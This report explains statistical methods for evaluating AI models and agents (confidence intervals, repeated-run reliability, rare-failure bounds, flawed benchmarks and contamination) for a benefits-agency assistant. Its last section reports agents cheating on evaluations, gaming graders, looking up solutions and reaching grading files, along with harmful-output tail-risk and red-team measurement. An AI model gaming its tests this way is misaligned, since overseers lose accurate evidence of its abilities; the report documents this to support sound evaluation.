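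The two estimates are usually close, but their uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed, so its uncertainty comes only from variation between repeated answers. Assistant A never changes its answers, so its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty, while its generalised accuracy is uncertain by 2.7 points either way. Benchmark accuracy suits a test with published questions, such as Wang's example of a driving theory exam. The agency needs generalised accuracy because next month's claimants will bring new cases.

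To estimate it, Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model. Such models are common in other fields. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes them as the standard technique in defence testing for data that fall into groups, such as all the results from one day of trials. A version for the benefits agency could look like this:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β_i + r_k + u_jk

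- **p** is the probability that version i of the assistant correctly answers question j in case file k. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, so the equation never predicts an accuracy above 100%.
- **α** is the baseline, the log-odds for a reference version on a typical question.
- **β_i** is the difference in capability between version i and the reference version. This is a fixed effect, meaning that the agency estimates a separate value for each version.
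- **r_k** is the effect of the case file, which is negative if the file is hard.
- **u_jk** is the effect of the individual question within the file.

The last two are random effects. The agency treats them as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero and estimates the spread of each, so it can generalize to files and questions outside the test. NIST's model has a random effect for question difficulty. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a random effect for the group to compare language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers.

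If the assistant has a 92% chance of answering a typical question correctly, the log-odds are 2.44. A file with an effect of −1 lowers the chance to 81%, and one with an effect of +1 raises it to 97%. The average of these two is 89%, which is lower than 92%. The agency therefore has to average the predicted probabilities over the whole spread of files and questions to get generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested their approach on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed model gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. Simple averaging over single answers was valid but least precise, and running more trials per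 question improved precision. The same method gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were too wide. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so one model can be better on a particular set of questions without good evidence that it would be better on similar ones.

The difficulty estimates also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either people and models struggle with different questions or the labels are wrong.

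The statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than logic questions, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator with money for more testing would probably gain more from writing new questions for the table task, but from repeating the existing questions for the logic task.

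These gains depend on extra assumptions, for example about how difficulty is distributed. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and that a failed check may reveal a problem with the benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute offers a related framework, HiBayES, for data with several levels, such as repeated attempts at each question, with questions grouped by subject. HiBayES is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data.

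### Comparing two versions

To find out whether a new version of the assistant is better than the old one, the agency should give both the same questions. Some questions are hard for both versions, and comparing the answers question by question removes this shared difficulty from the result.

Suppose the old version gets 368 of the 400 questions right and the new one gets 376, an improvement of two percentage points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests gives a 95% interval for the difference of −1.5 to 5.5 points, so the new version might well be worse. If the two versions' results differ on only 12 questions, with the new one right on 10 and the old one right on 2, the paired interval is 0.3 to 3.7 points, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. Both calculations treat the questions as independent. Miller provides a paired formula that allows for groups of related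 questions, and the agency should use it here.

Pairing works especially well when combined with repeated attempts. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 8, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because paired comparisons usually contain more prediction noise than data noise, as Wang found across many benchmarks.

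A planner can use the same reasoning to decide how many questions a comparison needs. Miller calculates that a paired test needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 per question for the difference between the two models' scores. The correlation of 0.5 that it assumes gives a variance of 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough. The advice is still reasonable, since many pairs of models differ by less than three points.

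When evaluators compare many models, some differences will look significant by chance, so they also have to correct for the number of comparisons. After this correction, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public comparison were not statistically significant.

### The dispute over small tests

Researchers dispute how to calculate an interval from the standard error, but not the formula for the standard error itself. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Miller recommends this method for tests with many questions.

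In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that evaluators increasingly use small, specialised tests, which may have too few questions for the normal approximation to hold. They simulated tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. For 19 out of 20, the interval extends above 100%.

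They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate consistent with the observed score. The Wilson interval is about 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. When questions were grouped, the normal interval was too narrow in their small tests even after a correction for grouping, and only a Bayesian model of the groups performed well.

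Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran further simulations for tests with 15 to 100 items, which also favoured the Wilson interval for a single score. For paired right-or-wrong results, an older and faster method by Bonett and Price was more dependable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. For tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which evaluators obtain by repeatedly resampling their own results, because most versions gave intervals that were too narrow.

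Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal method works with thousands of questions, and they deliberately name no exact cut-off. Their best argument is that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large tests, so there is little reason to risk the normal method. For the benefits assistant, the choice hardly matters. If the answers are treated as independent, the Wilson interval is 88.9% to 94.3%, which is less than half a point from the normal interval at either end. Ignoring the case files is a much bigger mistake, because it moves each end by about two points.

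### When more questions do not help

Psychologists also express measurement reliability as a number between 0 and 1: the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the people, or models, under test. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this idea to agents, whose scores depend on the harness as well as the model. In their analysis, the reliability of a ranking of models is

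M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h)).

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, and H is the variance from some models doing better with particular harnesses. E is the remaining variance, t is the number of tasks and h is the number of harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × h) but does not change H/h. If H is as large as M and the evaluator uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67, however many tasks there are.

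Across 22 agent benchmarks, rankings of complete systems (a model with its own harness) had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by less than 0.1. An agency buying a complete assistant can therefore trust such a ranking much more than a developer choosing a model to build on can. For rankings across diverse tasks, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

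The reliability of graders depends on the claim in the same way. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) used three language models, each with four prompts, to rate how appropriately language learners expressed themselves. The combined ratings had a reliability of 0.93 when the three models were treated as a sample of capable language models, and 0.98 when the claim was only about the judgement of those three. Either figure is valid, but an evaluator who reports 0.98 has to state that the claim covers only those three models.

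### What a narrow interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts only for the factors that the evaluator allowed to vary or included in the statistical model. If the agency tests one wording of the instructions, the interval applies only to that wording. If all the questions come from the past 12 months, it applies only to questions like those, however many the agency asks.

It also leaves out errors that push every score in the same direction. In Qiu's study of programming tasks, choosing repositories with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each contained, put the average score three to four points below the full benchmark's. The agency would risk a similar error if it gave every case file the same chance of selection. With 10,000 independent questions and a score of 92%, the agency's interval would run from 91.5% to 92.5%, and a three-point error would put the true rate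 well outside it. A grader that makes the same mistake every time would also bias the score.

A precise score also does not show that the test measures the right construct, since the same-month test of late payments would produce a precise score too. Because the score is an average, even an accurate one does not show whether a claimant who asks twice gets the same answer, or how often the assistant makes a rare but very harmful mistake.

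## How is the reliability of the system itself tested?

NIST's framework calls for demonstrating that an AI system is reliable, and an average score alone is not enough to do that. The agency also has to find out whether the benefits assistant gets the same questions wrong every time, how serious its worst errors are, and whether it will stay accurate after the supplier updates the model.

### The same average from different failures

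Suppose two systems each succeed 90% of the time but, like Assistants A and B in the previous section, fail in different ways. The steady system always fails the same tenth of its tasks, while the erratic one has a 90% chance of success on every attempt. If a tester runs each task eight times, the steady system succeeds all eight times on 90% of the tasks, but the erratic system does so on about 43% (0.9⁸).

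Testers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The tester calculates these for each task and then averages them over the tasks. Pass@8 is 90% for the steady system and almost 100% for the erratic one, so the two measures rank the systems in opposite orders.

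Pass@k suits cases where one success is enough, such as a programmer choosing among several code suggestions. It also suits tests for misuse, because an attacker who keeps asking for dangerous instructions needs only one harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Pass^k suits services in which every failure does harm, such as a system that issues refunds without supervision.

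To estimate pass^k from n attempts at a task, c of them successful, a tester calculates the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). If the benefits assistant gets a question right on four of its five attempts, the estimated chance that it is right twice running is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, and this shortcut is too optimistic on average.

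Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked the final state of the records, so an agent got no credit for merely reporting success. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. The figures for Kimi-K3 were 57.4% and 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times.

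If Claude Opus 5's chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row. Its results were closer to those of a system that succeeds on the same tasks every time, since about 71% of its successes came from tasks it never failed, compared with 31% for Kimi-K3.

The remedy also depends on the kind of failure. Running the erratic system five times and keeping the most common answer would raise its accuracy to about 99%, but would not improve the steady system's accuracy. Engineers can correct the steady system's failures or send those tasks to a person, provided they can recognise such tasks in advance. Until they do, the people who need those tasks done will get a wrong answer every time they ask.

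These calculations assume that attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs can share conditions such as a prompt template or cached data. Suppose a system always succeeds when its database responds quickly, succeeds 80% of the time when it responds slowly, and meets each condition half the time. Its average success rate is still 90%. But if all eight attempts fall under the same condition, the chance that all eight succeed is 58%, compared with 43% if the attempts were independent. A tester who runs every attempt on one quiet afternoon could see no failures, so the agency should spread its five attempts over several days.

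### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions and defines twelve metrics, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and industrial process control. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more reliable systems.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
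|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that differ between two runs' sequences |
| Consistency | Resources | A score that falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
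| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
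| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the set rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, counting low as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1 |

On outcome consistency, the steady system scores 1 and the erratic one 0.64. This metric isn't entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An equally erratic system with a 99% chance of success on each attempt would score 0.96. Using few runs per task makes a system look more consistent than it is. With five runs, the erratic system's expected score is about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

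The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were after each task.

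Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar types of action each time, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but several did much worse on GAIA when the same request was reworded.

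Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which matters to anyone who wants to check only the doubtful answers, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. If the benefits assistant were right 92% of the time and stated 92% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a caseworker could not use that figure to decide which answers to check.

Recent models also broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging it with the other dimensions could hide a rare disaster. But their separate safety score is also an average, so a system with a higher score can still be the more dangerous one. A system that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, while one that commits a severe violation, such as deleting customer records, in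 2% of tasks scores 0.98.

The evidence for slow progress is suggestive but narrow, because it comes from two benchmarks, one of them very small, each run with a single harness. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an article about an earlier version of the study, accept that other researchers might choose different metrics. To the objection that a sufficiently accurate system needs no separate measure of reliability, they reply that unsupervised, high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach it. They concede that a straight-line projection of the reliability trend would reach 100% in about three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the previous one. Consistency is also not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would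 be of little use.

A Princeton University group that includes several of the same researchers argued in its comment on NIST's draft benchmark guide that reliability should be an evaluation objective separate from capability. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement because they show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. It also asks evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the range of severity as well as the average, and not to present a single run as proof of a reliable capability.

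The proposal would make tests more expensive, but the benefits agency already plans five attempts at each question. It would only have to report the results for each question as well as the average.

### Rare and serious failures

Suppose the agency's greatest fear is that the assistant will reveal one claimant's personal details to another. It finds no such case in its test. If the true rate of a failure is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is approximately

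p = 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication with a new procedure. If there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore claim only that the rate is below 1%, and needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the evaluator needs about 47,400 trials in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an AI assistant that gives a million answers a year would still fail about 100 times a year.

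Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to defend safety benchmarks against the claim that they are worthless. About 300 prompts without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect result on it supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 1 in 700.

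The rule requires independent trials, and most tests don't provide them. The agency's 400 questions appear to give an upper bound of 0.75%, but if the error depends entirely on the case file, perhaps because two claimants share a name, the agency has run only 80 trials and the bound is about 3.7%. Test writers also tend to produce many prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of just 0.1 between their results, a set of prompts is equivalent to an independent set only about 29% as large. When a human tester adapts each message to the previous answer, the whole attack counts as one trial.

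Published figures can make the number of trials hard to determine. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the figures are for prompts rather than responses, so readers cannot work out what share of responses was harmful, which is the rate users would experience.

Trials also have to represent the conditions the claim covers. Evaluators looking for rare failures often write unusually provocative prompts, and the failure rate on those may be far higher or lower than in ordinary use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attacks might look more like the test prompts, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to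 compare them with. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that statistical certificates about agents hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

Researchers have begun to adapt methods that engineers use for rare events. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model so that harmful answers become more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the real one to produce a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a failure. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get matching estimates, and they could estimate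 probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The method needs access to the model's internals, so an agency that rents a model over the internet could not use it without the provider's help. It also estimates the risk for a given request, not how often such requests will arrive. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

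Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small sample of requests to try to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set was to produce an unwanted behaviour. They estimated the probability p that each sampled request would produce the behaviour and converted it to the score −ln(−ln p). They then fitted a straight line relating score to rarity for the ten highest scores, and extended it to predict the probability for the worst request in the larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

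A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones, so it reduces the number of trials needed but does not ensure that they are representative.

Evaluators still mostly cannot estimate the probability of even rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only of a very small model producing one particular token (a word or part of a word). Which method did best depended on whether underestimates or overestimates were treated as worse. For a catastrophic failure, an evaluator may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the probability.

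None of this yet gives the benefits agency a less demanding substitute for 30,000 trials. The agency would do better to make it harder for the assistant to fail in this way, for example by giving it access only to the file of the claimant who is asking. The agency can then test that restriction directly.

### Testing again after a change

A reliable system must keep working for a given time, but a test covers only the system as it was on the day of the test. The agency already plans to retest after some changes, but others are easier to miss, such as a department altering the format of a database or claimants starting to ask about different problems. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, even without a known change, in case reliability has declined.

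The agency could extend its plan with a list of triggers.

| Trigger | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | Runs a full test on new case files, and repeats the old questions to compare the versions |
| New benefit rules | Writes new questions and a new answer key for the affected benefits |
| Changed database or tool | Repeats the old questions, five times each |
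| Serious error or a cluster of complaints | Reviews similar live answers and tests that type of case |
| No known change | Grades a random sample of live answers every month |

Repeating the old questions after a change can reveal losses that barely affect the average score. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests to compare the number of tasks an agent completes on all of its runs before and after a change. Suppose that after an update, 30 of the agency's questions drop from five correct attempts to four, while 12 rise from four to five. The average falls by only 0.9 points, but if the questions were independent, a split as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The agency should also read the 30 questions, since they may all concern the same benefit.

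Monthly monitoring, like the original test, needs a rule fixed in advance. Suppose specialists grade 100 random live answers a month, and the agency orders a full test if they find 15 or more errors. If accuracy stays at 92%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 1% of months. If accuracy falls to 85%, the chance of an alarm is about 54% a month, or 90% within three months. A fall to 89% or 90% could go unnoticed for many months, so an agency that wants to detect such small changes has to grade more answers or combine several months' results.

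There is little guidance on testing the reliability of the system itself. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts, who considered continued monitoring as important as field tests because an agent's behaviour may change in use. The paper describes practical methods for measuring drift over long periods as largely unexplored. For AI security, NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating.

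Live use also produces far more cases than any test, so rare failures are more likely to appear. But the agency can count only the failures that somebody notices. A claimant who sees a stranger's details will probably report it, but one who is wrongly told they are not entitled to a benefit may leave without complaining. To find that kind of error, the agency has to keep grading random answers even when nobody complains.

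## What can make a score wrong even when the test is well conceived?

The marks behind the agency's score of 92%, which it has so far trusted, could be wrong. The answer key may contain mistakes, the model may have seen the answers during training, the harness may have faults, or the grader may have misjudged what the model wrote.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports from public software projects. A model has to repair each bug well enough to pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three engineers had checked each of 1,699 candidate problems, but many faults survived. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found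 serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail missing from the bug report. One test called a new function by name, so a correct repair failed if it gave the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the report didn't describe. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three bugs. The description covered only one of them but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

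The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, all of which were hard for o3. That is about 82 of the full set of 500, or 16%. If no honest repair could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI, an independent research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

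OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

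Some of these faults raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little to detect an incomplete repair. The AI agents put that figure at 4.1%. An audit that starts from a model's failures will tend to miss such tasks, because models pass them.

Answer keys can also be wrong for questions that have a single right answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists and asked for numerical results, so that they could compare answers without an AI grader. At first they marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When the physicists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

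Such reversals become more likely as models improve. If a share k of the keys and a share m of the model's answers are wrong, and both kinds of error are rare and unrelated, then the key is wrong in about k / (k + m) of the disagreements. That is one disagreement in eleven when 1% of keys and 10% of answers are wrong, and three in five when 3% of keys and 2% of answers are wrong.

Physicists audited six published benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). On the three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and exams, the benchmark or its grader was at fault in 148 of the 152 apparent failures they examined, an even higher proportion. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions,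 the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit.

That rise is hard to interpret because, for four of the six benchmarks, including this one, the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt and removed the flawed ones. This cut the physics questions from 202 to 116. A model that answered 47.3% of the 202 correctly would score about 82% on the remaining 116 if only questions it had failed were removed, so the removals alone could account for the rise. The experts had good reason to remove those questions, but equally flawed questions that the model had passed stayed in.

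The benefits agency should expect most disagreements between the assistant and the answer key to be the assistant's errors, since the assistant is wrong about one time in ten. But a dozen errors in the key could lower the assistant's score by three percentage points. Two specialists who write the key independently will catch each other's slips, but not a shared misreading of the rules. A good place to look for shared misreadings is in the questions where every version of the assistant is marked wrong for the same answer.

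### Answers the model has already seen

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified required details that nobody could infer from the bug report, yet GPT-5.2 supplied them. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the report did not name, and the model's written reasoning included both the parameter and the software release that introduced it. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score's rise over the previous six months.

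The likely cause is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on public code, and both the bug reports and the repairs were public. To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task. GPT-5 had the correct repair and 15 turns to vary its approach. Another model rated how much each reply revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the information away itself. All three models could reproduce repairs or exact details of some problems. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of the description and the changed line of code.

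A probe like this can prove that a model was trained on an item, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because training data may improve a model's score even when the model can't reproduce it.

Test designers can add a canary string, a unique piece of text, to their files so that developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training. This works only if developers look for the string and people who copy the questions copy the string too.

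New questions are a better defence, though a temporary one. As far as Chandra and colleagues knew, none of their answers was public when they ran the test, but some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so a leak was possible. Without web access, Astra's score fell from 98% to 92%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92% either way. The models had evidently memorised much of the physics literature, which is not contamination, because physicists are supposed to know it. The problems are now public, and future models may train on them.

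Test questions stay useful for longer when they are kept private. In July NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers never see. Organisations with unpublished data submit the data and a task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The first results cover one model on three tasks, involving quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, so a good AITE result would not replace the benefits agency's own test.

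Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official answers to CritPt, another of the physics benchmarks, so their experts worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they covered, before any were changed, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. But without the official answers or marks for each question, they could not establish which of the published marks were wrong. A trusted body that holds private questions can reduce this problem by letting independent experts inspect them in confidence.

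The agency's test questions come from private case files, so they are unlikely to be on the public web. The agency could still leak them itself, because a supplier that runs the assistant may keep the questions. Developers who study the errors also turn the questions into tuning data. The agency should forbid the supplier from training on the questions and judge each new version on new case files.

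### Faults in the harness, and ways round the task

Evaluations of agents can go wrong in more ways than evaluations of chatbots, because agents need tools and a working environment. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the agent passes if, and only if, it completed the task. They developed a checklist from these conditions and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The table gives some of the effects they measured, including one on an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench.

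| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (paid software jobs) | Agents can reach the files that grade them | Up to 100% without completing a job |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
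| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looks for traces of an attack and not for its success | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena (use of websites) | The grader accepts irrelevant text and some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Real websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

An agent that did nothing scored higher on τ-bench than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The benchmark also underrated other agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the records of 13 agents on its 50 airline tasks and judged 25 of the tasks faulty. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Without these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent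 completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. However, the researchers had looked for faults mainly among tasks that nearly every agent failed. Removing 25 such tasks would roughly double the score whatever the reason for the failures, so the claim that the benchmark underrated agents depends on their manual check of each task.

Some agents pass tests by cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent finds the answer during the test, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded by cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded by looking up solutions and at least 0.2% by grader gaming.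 On an internal version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% succeeded by grader gaming.

Known cheating mattered much less than faulty tests did on SWE-bench Verified. But a five-point change in score can reverse the order of two models on CVE-Bench, and a stronger model may find more ways to cheat. If one model breaks unclear rules more readily than another, comparing their scores partly measures that difference.

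According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI has responded by running coding tests offline and limiting internet access in security tests to software installation and approved websites. It recommends removing traces of the solution from the environment, protecting the files used for scoring, and adding checks that the agent doesn't know about. It also rewrote its rules. The old instructions for CVE-Bench barred agents from looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, even though CAISI considered it reasonable for them to inspect the software's source code, as human researchers often do.

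CAISI also discovered that it had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators had run it without, so their scores were not directly comparable. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a setting, and CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the other evaluators had published.

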